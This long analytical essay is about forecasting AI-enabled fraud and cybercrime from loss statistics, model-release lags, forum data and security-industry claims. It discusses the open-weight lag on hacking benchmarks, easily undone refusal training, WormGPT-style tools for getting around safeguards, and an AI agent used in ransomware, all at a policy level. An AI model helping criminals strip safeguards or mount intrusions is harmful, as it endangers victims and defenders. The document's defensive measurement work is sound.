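For predicting change, the exact reporting rate matters less than whether it stays the same. If victims report 5% of losses every year, a 20% rise in reported losses means a 20% rise in fraud losses. But the rate can change for mundane reasons. The FTC cites research finding that a redesign of its complaints website substantially increased the number of reports. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign could have mistaken the increase for a rise in fraud.

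### Other official loss figures

The FTC's figures also rose in 2025, to 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, from 2.6 million reports and about $12.8 billion the year before. About half of the money went to investment scams. The growth came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The FTC's database includes some complaints from IC3, so its agreement with the FBI's figures is not independent evidence, and adding the two totals would count some complaints twice. The FTC's headline figures divide losses by type of scam, payment method and how the scammer made contact, but not by whether AI was involved.

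British figures come mainly from banks. UK Finance, their trade body, counts confirmed cases of unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses someone's card or account without permission, and authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the customer to send the money. Payment Expert (2026) reports that unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million. According to UK Finance (2026), authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million, including £221.5 million from investment fraud, which rose by 40%. Combined losses rose by 4% to £1.28 billion.

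British victims of authorised fraud have a strong reason to report it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) finds that victims got back 88% of eligible losses in the first year of new reimbursement rules. The British data may therefore miss fewer cases than the American data. But the rules could also have encouraged more victims to report, which would make fraud appear to grow faster than it did.

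Average losses in Britain and the United States aren't directly comparable. The average loss to authorised fraud in Britain was about £2,300, and 71% of cases were purchase scams, such as paying for goods that never arrive. The FBI's mean of $20,700 is higher mostly because it covers a different mix of crimes, not because the victims are richer or more gullible.

UK Finance believes that AI has made it easier to become a fraudster, but its headline figures don't show how many cases involved AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* takes the two-thirds of authorised fraud cases that began online as a sign of AI use. This is weak evidence, because online scams were common long before chatbots. The FBI's label is crude, but it at least records something about AI in each complaint.

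Australia's figures illustrate why total losses shouldn't be treated as a measure of criminal technology. Bagdoyan cites the Australian government's finding that reported scam losses fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The government credits its National Anti-Scam Centre, which shares information among police, industry and consumer groups. The figures don't show how AI has affected Australian victims since 2023, and a total for all scams can't isolate AI's effect in any year. But if the government is right about the cause, better defences can reduce losses even while criminals are gaining new tools.

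## Measuring the lag after a model release

When a powerful new model is released, forecasters want to know how soon criminals will use it and how soon victims will lose money. Four delays separate the release from the published loss figures. Capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. Adoption lag is the time between a model's release and its use by criminals. Harm lag is the time between that use and measurable loss or damage, and reporting lag is the time between the loss and when it appears in published figures.

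### How the lags add up and overlap

Adding the four lags can give the wrong date because some can overlap. Suppose that on 1 March 2025 a company releases the first model able to hold a convincing fraudulent phone call, with safeguards meant to prevent such calls. One gang waits for an open-weight model that nobody supervises, while another risks using the closed model. The dates in this example are invented.

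| Event | Gang that waits | Gang that uses the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model comes out | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2025 |
| Open-weight model matches it | 1 July 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Gang uses AI regularly | 1 September 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Losses become measurable | 1 November 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Losses appear in the FBI's annual figures | April 2026 | April 2026 |

For the gang that waits, the lags add up to 13 months: four for capability, two for adoption, two for harm and five for reporting. For the other gang, the capability lag overlaps with the adoption and harm lags and adds no delay. Its victims lose money four months earlier, but the FBI publishes once a year, so both gangs' losses appear on the same day and readers can't tell from the annual figures which gang waited.

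Deciding when the harm lag ends is often a matter of judgement. Hughes and colleagues observe that criminal innovations take a long time to mature and that many experiments fail before they grow, so the first victim may come long before the total harm is noticeable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) associates October 2026 with when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", six months after the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two closed models that were much better at hacking than earlier ones. But Lambert is referring to a wave of newly disclosed software flaws, and someone counting financial losses might choose a later date.

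### How far open-weight models are behind

Capability lag is the easiest of the four to measure, because model releases and test scores are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of AI ability that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

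Kimi did not get worse in those 29 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If a new open-weight leader appeared every three months, and each was two months behind when released, the gap would swing between two and five months. A single figure therefore depends partly on when the gap is measured.

Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity is twice as long, at six to seven months. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which places it between the closed models of March and April. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165 in April.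 Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Much of the contrast between open-weight models' three-month lag in general ability and their six- or seven-month lag in hacking comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available when Epoch made its estimate. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when it came out in July, so by late October it was about six months behind on Raschka's own index. The timeline of open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 under August. In that month it was only four or five months behind the closed models with similar cyber scores. Measured at release, the gap is two to three months for the two Kimi models in general ability and four to five months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity, which is a smaller difference than the headline figures suggest.

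In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stops halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lag in cybersecurity appears to be shrinking.

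The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses different benchmarks for different periods to allow for changes in difficulty, since a test that every model passes would show no gap.

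Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and expresses task length as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla puts the closed models' tasks at 1.74 times the length of the open-weight models' tasks. The closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is:

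log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, November 2026, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, June 2026, at release | 4 months |
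| AISI | Long simulated attack, June 2026, at release | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general estimates are reasonable for forecasting scam messages. AISI's simulated attack is the closest match for forecasting computer break-ins carried out with little human help, although it includes no defenders trying to stop the model.

All of these estimates start from the public release of a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The public release date is usually the right starting point for measuring how a capability spreads to criminals, because they can't use a model that has never left the company.

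### Why a release date can mislead: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that people could use the model immediately through the company's apps and paid API, but that the weights would follow by 4 November. For those 12 days, Moonshot could monitor users and cut them off, as the developer of a closed model can. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that "open-weight" was only an intention until the weights came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. If a forecaster measures the lag from a model's announcement, it will include days when criminals could not yet download the weights.

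Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the downloadable model's training data to limit misuse. The company then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
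| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. How much they delayed the spread of a dangerous capability depends on the threshold for danger. If the threshold is 80%, the released model reaches it anyway. If it is 85%, the released model falls short, but criminals could use DeepSeek's model instead. The cuts kept a dangerous capability out of open-weight models only if the threshold is between 85.7% and 90.5%. Even this limited effect is useful, and it fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do.

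Raschka's 64-day figure doesn't capture any of this, because a general index may barely change when a model loses some of its hacking ability. Anyone forecasting intrusion needs a separate date for each capability, even when one model has them all.

People with the weights can also train the model further, so the cuts may not last. AISI warns that people who have the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Leaving material out of the training data should be harder to undo, because someone would have to teach the model what it never learned. Moonshot's results don't show how much work that would take.

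Whether criminals can use a released model also depends on hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals who wanted to use it would have to rent suitable machines or buy access from someone who had them.

### Dated cases of criminal adoption

Researchers have to find dated examples of criminal use to measure adoption lag, because benchmark scores give no information about it. The cases below differ considerably in what they record.

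| Model and release | Criminal activity | Delay | What the second date records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | WormGPT on sale, July 2023 | About 25 months | An offer |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Advert for a criminal "alternative to ChatGPT", January–March 2023 | 1–4 months | An offer |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Discussion on the XSS forum, reportedly by 2 February 2025 | 13 days | A mention |
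| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Mass use for coding on underground forums, from January 2026 | About 2 months | Sustained use |
| Unknown image model | Service making false identity documents, by 2024 | Unknown | An official alert |
| Unknown video model | Deepfake video call that deceived an employee of Arup, January 2024 | Unknown | A confirmed theft |

In July 2023, the security company SlashNext drew attention to WormGPT, which it described as based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Hughes and colleagues quote the advert for an alternative to ChatGPT and supply the forum data on the spread of Claude. They don't specify a version of Claude, so the two-month delay assumes that Opus 4.5 was the model that persuaded forum members to switch.

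The DeepSeek date is the least certain. Dupont and colleagues found 17 threads that mention DeepSeek, but these show only that discussion began within about six months of R1's release.

The image and video cases have no usable starting date. TRM's account of FinCEN's 2024 alert doesn't identify the model behind the false-document service. Hong Kong police announced in February 2024 that an employee had sent about HK$200 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, but they didn't identify the software. Arup, a British engineering company, didn't confirm that it was the victim until May.

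WormGPT and DeepSeek alone can't show that adoption lag fell from two years to two weeks, because the first lag is measured to a product and the second to a mention. A forum member can post about a new model within minutes of hearing about it, while a seller has to set the model up, build a website, write an advert and arrange payment. A like-for-like comparison would need either the first forum post about GPT-J or the first criminal product built on R1.

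The starting date for WormGPT's lag is also questionable. GPT-J was available to anyone for 17 months before ChatGPT's release, but few people outside the field had seen what a chatbot could do. ChatGPT then created the demand, and WormGPT went on sale less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. That interval is a reasonable measure of how quickly sellers respond to a popular product, but not of how quickly they adopt a new open-weight model.

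The earliest known date can also move earlier as researchers search more material. Lin and colleagues found no Dark AI advert from before April 2023, but Hughes and colleagues quoted one that appeared before the end of March. A delay based on the first known advert is an upper limit, since an earlier one may exist on a forum that nobody has searched.

Thread counts avoid relying on a single post. In the Cambridge data, discussion of chatbot quality and AI-written articles changed soon after ChatGPT came out. Discussion of two subjects closer to crime rose a few months later. One was WormGPT and ways around safeguards, and the other was the resale of credits for using OpenAI's models. The first adverts therefore came before any general rise in discussion. This delay is the best evidence of how forum members responded as a group, but Hughes and colleagues don't measure it exactly. Their topic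 model was also especially likely to leave small new subjects ungrouped, so the rise may have started earlier than the graph shows.

Discussion of image generation stayed at about the same level when new models came out, apart from a small burst. The same was true of voice cloning, which forum members had been discussing since before ChatGPT. Thread counts for these technologies show no clear response from which to measure a lag.

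### Counting the models that criminals did not adopt

Every row in the table of cases describes something that criminals adopted, because nobody writes a case study of a model that criminals ignored. This makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is, just as surveying only people who have found a job would underestimate how long a job search takes.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods from medicine, can account for models that have not yet appeared in a criminal product. Doctors use it to estimate how long patients live after treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. Leaving those patients out because their survival times are unknown would make the treatment look much worse than it is. Here, a model's release corresponds to treatment, and its first appearance in a criminal product corresponds to death.

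Suppose researchers follow six open-weight models. Criminals adopt three of them, after one, two and six months. They have not adopted two others after a full year, or the last one, which came out three months ago. A study of the adopted models alone would report a median delay of two months.

The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes all six. Each time criminals adopt a model, researchers calculate what share of the models still under observation at that point remained unadopted. They then multiply these shares together.

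| Months after release | Unadopted models still under observation | Newly adopted | Estimated share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The newest model counts only in the first two rows because nobody knows yet whether criminals will adopt it after the third month. The estimated share of models still unadopted first falls below half at six months, so the median delay is six months instead of two. Criminals also leave an estimated 44% of models unadopted for at least a year, which the case studies could not have shown.

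To do this with real data, researchers need a list of models that doesn't depend on what criminals did. Lambert's timeline contains 18 important open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. Researchers could search the forum archives for the first product based on each model, or record that they had found none by a certain date. A list of important models is still biased, since people may consider a model important partly because it became popular. It would be safer to include every model that scored above a fixed level when it came out.

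The method assumes that models observed for only a short time are otherwise like the rest. That could easily be wrong, because the newest models have the shortest records and are also the most capable. If criminals find them more attractive, estimates based mainly on older models will overstate the lag for newer ones. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that nobody adopted from one whose users kept quiet about it.

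Researchers could use survival analysis to properly test whether adoption is getting faster. They could draw one curve for models released in 2023 and 2024 and another for later models, using the first advert as the event in both. Lambert's timeline has eight models in the earlier group and ten in the later one, so only a very large change would be distinguishable from chance.

### When an open release matters

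Capability lag hardly matters for much everyday fraud, because criminals mostly use mainstream closed products. A romance scammer who wants better English can get it from an ordinary chatbot the day it comes out. An equally good open-weight model released four months later gives him little he didn't already have.

An open release matters more when the developer of a closed model would refuse the request, notice the misuse or close the account. AISI explains that the developer permanently loses these powers once others have the weights.

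Price can matter too. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets may prefer cheap attempts that usually fail. (Criminals using stolen accounts pay none of these prices.)

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate restricting access to the most capable closed ones. "Moot" seems too strong, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed models. The gap is only a few months,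 but a company can repair a lot of software in that time if it starts immediately.

A forecaster can combine the two routes by estimating when each would give criminals a usable tool and taking the earlier date. For scam messages, the closed route might take one month and the open route five, so the open release doesn't change the date. For a well-safeguarded capability, criminals might need ten months to misuse a closed model reliably. If an open-weight model matches it after six months and adoption takes one more, they will have the capability after seven months. Safeguards that held for 20 months instead of ten would not delay them, but a later open-weight release would, until the closed route became faster.

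## Correcting for what the sources miss or exaggerate

Much of the evidence on criminal adoption is what people chose to write where outsiders could read it. Criminals with good tools may say nothing, while others advertise tools that don't exist. The table lists eight sources of error, whether each usually raises or lowers a count of AI posts or adverts, and something an analyst could do about it.

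| Source of error | Effect on the count | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Successful criminals keep quiet | Too low | Compare with the scams and attacks that defenders intercept |
| Organised groups and states avoid open forums | Too low | Add incident investigations and seized records |
| Closures push people into private channels | Too low | Report totals with and without the closed forum |
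| Police, bank staff and researchers post and buy | Too high | Check whether the trend survives without new accounts |
| Chatbots write posts | Too high | Remove forum-run bots and count established accounts |
| Press stories start discussions | Too high for a while | Set aside threads that only discuss the news |
| Sellers exaggerate | Too high | Count products that buyers received and that worked |
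| Collectors add or lose forums | Either way | Use only forums with continuous coverage |

As with victims' reporting rates, a constant error has little effect on a forecast based on growth, but an error that changes over time looks like a change in crime.

### Criminals who stay out of sight

Someone with a profitable method has good reason to hide it from imitators. In a 2023 post from the sample that Hughes and colleagues read, a forum member wrote that the successful few would never want attention, while most people fail and a few set themselves up as gurus. If so, much of the public advice comes from people who earn more from giving advice than from using the methods they describe.

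Organised gangs and intelligence services have even less reason to post. Hughes and colleagues warn that the open forums they studied don't show closed groups, larger operations or people who only talk privately. A gang could use a tool for a year before anyone mentions it in public, and an adoption date taken from a forum would then be a year late.

Some measures don't depend on what criminals say. In Help Net Security, Dupont suggests watching how many scam messages and calls defenders intercept, how well coordinated the campaigns are, and how many new accounts appear on platforms that scammers use. These measures would also cover criminals who never post. But a surge of coordinated messages doesn't show whether AI caused it.

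Conversations can also move from forums and markets to Telegram. In November 2025, Flare, the company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data, collected more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels, and about 150,000 posts a day from forums and markets. Even if the Telegram figure covers the whole month, Flare collected roughly 50 times as many messages as posts, though many chat messages are only a few words long.

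When a forum closes, counting adverts across all forums understates growth in the trade, while counting only those on the surviving forums overstates it. Suppose five forums carry 100 AI adverts each and one shuts. Half of its sellers move to the other four forums and half to private chats, and the total amount of trade doesn't change. The visible total falls from 500 to 450, a drop of 10%, but an analyst who follows only the four surviving forums sees a rise from 400 to 450, or 12.5%. Publishing both figures would at least give a range that includes the true change of zero.

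Collectors can create a similar break even when nothing has changed on the forums. The jump in matching threads in the 2026 extension of the Cambridge sample may partly be such a break. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a new topic model to the longer sample, and it produced 142 topics instead of 122. Anyone looking for a trend should therefore compare the 2026 counts with the new model's counts for earlier months, not the old model's.

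### Posts that don't reflect criminal use

A news story can start a forum discussion, which a security company then counts, and the count can become another news story. Hughes and colleagues found long threads speculating about Dark AI products, which the press had covered heavily, but few accounts of anyone using them successfully. In 2024, people who said they had developed one widely reported criminal chatbot complained about the coverage and described the product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

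To counter falling activity, some forums introduced chatbots that expand news bulletins into posts, so a press story can produce forum content without any criminal reading it. Deleting every post that sounds machine-written would go too far, because it would also remove posts by members who had adopted AI. By 2026, many members were using it to polish their writing.

The error from undercover work is the hardest of these to measure, because undercover work succeeds only if nobody notices it. Researchers also buy products, and the team that traced 84 payments to WormGPT had paid for it, so its own payment may be included in the total.

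Defenders could disrupt a market by adding adverts to it. Herley and Florêncio work through an earlier proposal of this kind in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 stolen card numbers a day at $1.25 each, and each number costs the seller $1.00 to obtain and earns the buyer $1.50. If police add 1,000 worthless numbers, a number is worth only $0.75 to a buyer on average, which is less than the $1.00 it costs to obtain a real one. Trade then stops, although a researcher counting adverts would see the market double.

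### How cheats make a market look bigger

The police may not need to do this, because criminals already cheat each other. Herley and Florêncio, the two Microsoft researchers who also criticised loss surveys, made this argument in 2009 about public chat channels where people traded stolen cards and passwords.

They start from the economist George Akerlof's theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $10,000, spread evenly across that range, and buyers value every car at one and a half times as much. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. On average, those cars are worth $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $6,000. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than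 its owner does.

Buyers of stolen card numbers also can't tell whether a number works or how many other people have bought it. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine number passes.

Herley and Florêncio compare the cheats, known as "rippers", to a tax on every purchase, and estimate the tax from prices. Suppose a working card number earns a buyer $35 on average, because banks block 90% of the fraud, and numbers sell for $3.50. A buyer who wants to double his money needs an average of $7 from each purchase. Since $7 is a fifth of $35, the price implies that only a fifth of the numbers work and that cheats sell the other 80%. Out of 1,000 sales, honest sellers would receive $700 and cheats $2,800.

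The 80% depends heavily on the assumptions. If banks blocked 95% of the fraud, a good card number would earn $17.50 and the same calculation would give 60%. But under a wide range of assumptions, the price of the goods on offer can be a very poor guide to the money criminals make. The security company Symantec had estimated the potential value of the card numbers it saw advertised at $5.3 billion, while the asking prices came to $163 million. Herley and Florêncio assume that a quarter of the numbers sold and that the buyers doubled their money, which gives about $82 million, a figure they still consider too high.

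People who find reliable partners can avoid the tax by continuing to deal with them. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect the most profitable criminals to work in closed groups, leaving the public channels to newcomers and the people who cheat them. Adverts would then overstate the amount of trade and understate what the best criminals can do.

The argument fits some current markets better than others. The chat channels of 2009 protected buyers with little more than lists of known cheats, who could return under new names. Many later markets have escrow and deposits, and the $31 billion that passed through Huione Guarantee shows that criminals can trade on a huge scale this way. Dark AI sales look much more like the old channels, since some buyers received nothing and others got an ordinary open-weight model.

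Stolen AI accounts fall somewhere in between, because even a seller with a working login can sell the same login to ten people, which would count as ten sales.

Exaggeration may also change what analysts are trying to measure. Herley and Florêncio argue that inflated estimates of criminal earnings attract newcomers, who make little money but still do damage. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails to make 28 sales worth $2,731, and everyone else had to filter or delete the rest. Exaggerated reports of AI crime could similarly lead to more attempts without creating many successful criminals.

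### What silence on a forum can show

Hughes and colleagues accept that the most effective users of AI may not talk about it, but they expect real gains to show up in tools and guides for sale. AI is fashionable, so a seller could use it to stand out, and a hacker who demonstrated a working method would gain status among other hackers. The researchers would also expect a breakthrough made in a closed group to spread to the forums.

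Forum members left plenty of evidence where AI did change a business, as with mass-produced web articles, but the researchers found nobody selling AI services to run servers or manage hijacked computers.

That absence is more informative because these markets are dishonest. Scammers will advertise whatever people want to buy, whether or not it exists, so an advert for a new AI tool is weak evidence that the tool works. But if nobody was even pretending to sell such services, there was probably little demand for them among forum members.

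Silence in these markets is much weaker evidence about people who could build the tool themselves. Someone whose software reliably stole $10,000 a week would be foolish to sell it to competitors for $100. The title *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* refers to this problem, which is the best objection to the Cambridge argument about silence.

Hughes and colleagues also interpret silence in two ways. They take the decline in talk about AI-written articles as a sign of success, but the lack of talk about AI hacking as a sign that little has happened. These interpretations are compatible, because discussion of article writing peaked before it declined, while hacking had no comparable period of shared success. A method that spreads through a public forum should cause a burst of discussion there before it becomes routine, but one that spreads inside a gang may not.

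How much an analyst should infer from finding no trace of an AI tool therefore depends on who would be using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a 50% chance that criminals are using AI for some purpose, and that no traces would appear if they weren't. If small-time criminals would leave a visible trace 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 17%. If a closed gang would leave one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to 44%. Traces also take time to appear, so finding nothing for a month is weaker evidence than finding nothing for a year.

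### Two corrections to the Cambridge counts

Hughes and colleagues give enough detail to correct two of their counts, at least roughly. An AI model flagged 2,603 of 97,895 threads as being about vibe coding. On reading them, the researchers found that about 80% were relevant, which leaves roughly 2,080. But the model also missed some relevant threads, and nobody measured how many. The corrected total is:

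Relevant threads = threads flagged × share of flagged threads that are relevant ÷ share of relevant threads that the model flagged

If the model found half of the relevant threads, the total would be 2,603 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 4,160. That is 4.2% of the sample, compared with the 2.7% the model flagged. If it found 80% of them, the wrongly flagged threads and the missed ones would cancel out, and 2,603 would be about right.

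The 80% is a rough impression from reading, and the 50% is an assumption. Researchers could replace the assumption with an estimate by reading a random sample of the 95,292 threads that the model labelled "other". If the model did miss 2,080 threads, a sample of 300 would contain only six or seven of them, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 65, enough to estimate the number missed to within about a quarter.

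The second correction concerns the topic model, which leaves a thread ungrouped when it can't find enough similar ones. To check it, the researchers looked at six boards on one site that were devoted to AI. The model had left 43.7% of the threads there ungrouped, so it had grouped 56.3%. If it does equally well elsewhere, a count of 100 AI threads stands for:

100 ÷ 0.563 ≈ 178

This assumes that every thread on the six boards was about AI, that the model put all the grouped ones into AI topics, and that it put no threads about other subjects there. It also assumes that the model misses the same share of AI threads on every forum and in every month. If it put some AI threads into other topics, 178 is too low.

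AI is still a minor subject after the correction. The 11 AI topics never had more than 100 threads in a month, and even the corrected figure of 178 would be less than 7% of the roughly 2,600 threads a month that matched the search terms. Multiplying the two corrections would be wrong, because one applies to threads about AI-assisted coding and the other to AI topics in general.

The assumption of a constant share is the most likely to mislead a forecaster. The model forms a topic only from ten or more similar threads. If nine threads discuss a new criminal use of AI, the count for that use will be zero, and multiplying by 1.78 will leave it at zero. When a tenth thread appears, the count could jump to ten. For early warning, reading the latest ungrouped threads would be more useful than correcting the totals.

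### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Security companies can see attacks that never appear on forums, but they also sell protection against those attacks. Dupont and colleagues describe an industry habit of marketing through "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Their example is a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, written with the security company Safe Security.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as a co-founder. The paper urged executives to adopt AI-powered defences.

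Siegel and colleagues counted 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks recorded for 2024, or 80.83%, as AI-driven. They labelled eight ransomware groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, including 815 by LockBit, without establishing that each attack involved AI. This method can exaggerate the use of AI, because a group that uses it for one task may not use it in every attack.

The evidence for the labels was also thin. Only two of the eight references given for the groups mention AI in their titles. The reference for Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the attacks being counted. The other is a security company's report on FunkSec, which it describes as allegedly powered by AI. If only FunkSec's 74 attacks counted, AI's share would be 2.6%, and adding Akira's would raise it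 to 13.8%. Both figures assume that each group used AI in every attack.

The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, which is further reason for doubt.

The claim became stronger as it spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a security trade publication that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the figure came from comprehensive real-world data. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew its paper after criticism from security experts, including Kevin Beaumont, who dismissed it as almost complete nonsense. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

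The counting method, not the commercial interest, proves that the figure was wrong, and anyone could have checked the method by adding up the eight groups. Victims' reports would have been no better as a measure, since victims rarely see how the attackers worked.

A similar number appeared a year later in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. AI tools were far better by October 2026, so a high share was more plausible. But "linked to" could mean that an AI agent broke into the network, that a criminal used a chatbot to polish the ransom note, or that the gang had once used AI for something else. A forecaster can't use the 84% without knowing which of these it counts.

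Investigators can avoid much of this ambiguity by examining attacks one at a time. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware operation in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. As of November 2026, it was the first such case his team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Forecasters can't calculate a percentage from one case, but they could track the share from year to year if companies published how many attacks they examined and in how many they found AI.

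## Testing whether the signal leads, and turning it into a probability

After correcting a count for bias, an analyst still needs to test whether it changes before the outcome does. This requires two series that cover the same period, such as quarterly counts of adverts for criminal AI tools and of AI-assisted intrusions. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the data as they stood on each forecast date. Databases change afterwards, and a later correction can give the forecast information that nobody had at the time. *Data Modelling for Predicting Exploits* deals with this by using a database's change log to restore records to how they looked about eight days after publication. Without a log, the analyst has to save her own copy every quarter.
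2. Remove trends, usually by comparing the change from one quarter to the next instead of the totals.
3. Compare several lags in both directions, for example from adverts four quarters ahead of intrusions to adverts four quarters behind. That makes nine comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 37%.
4. Predict data that played no part in fitting the model. The analyst might fit it to the first eight quarters, forecast the ninth, then add the ninth and forecast the tenth.
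5. Score the forecasts against simpler predictors, such as model release dates. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16, and the lower score is better.

### Why two rising lines prove nothing

Suppose there are 100 adverts at the start and 20 more each quarter, while intrusions start at 10 and rise by 5 each quarter. After *t* quarters there are 100 + 20*t* adverts. To test whether adverts lead by *k* quarters, the analyst compares intrusions with the earlier number of adverts:

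100 + 20(*t* − *k*) = (100 − 20*k*) + 20*t*

Applying a lag changes only the starting number, so the series is still a rising straight line, and any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1. The analyst will therefore find a perfect correlation whether they assume that adverts lead by a year, that intrusions lead by a year, or any lag in between. Quarterly changes reveal the problem, because one series always rises by 20 and the other by 5, which leaves no variation to compare.

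Real series rise unevenly, and that unevenness can show which one leads. Suppose adverts rise by 10, 40, 10, 20, 50, 10, 10 and 30 over eight quarters, while intrusions rise by 2 in the first quarter and, in each later quarter, by a tenth of the previous quarter's rise in adverts.

| Comparison | Correlation of totals | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions one quarter ahead of adverts | 0.95 | −0.44 |
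| Same quarter | 0.96 | −0.42 |
| Adverts one quarter ahead of intrusions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This example was built so that adverts lead, but the correlations of totals barely show it. A little random error would make the three correlations impossible to tell apart. If both series grow by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount, the analyst should compare growth rates.

### Granger causality and the shortage of data

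In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a more demanding test. The analyst first forecasts intrusions from past intrusions alone, then adds past advert counts. If the forecasts improve by more than chance would explain, adverts "Granger-cause" intrusions.

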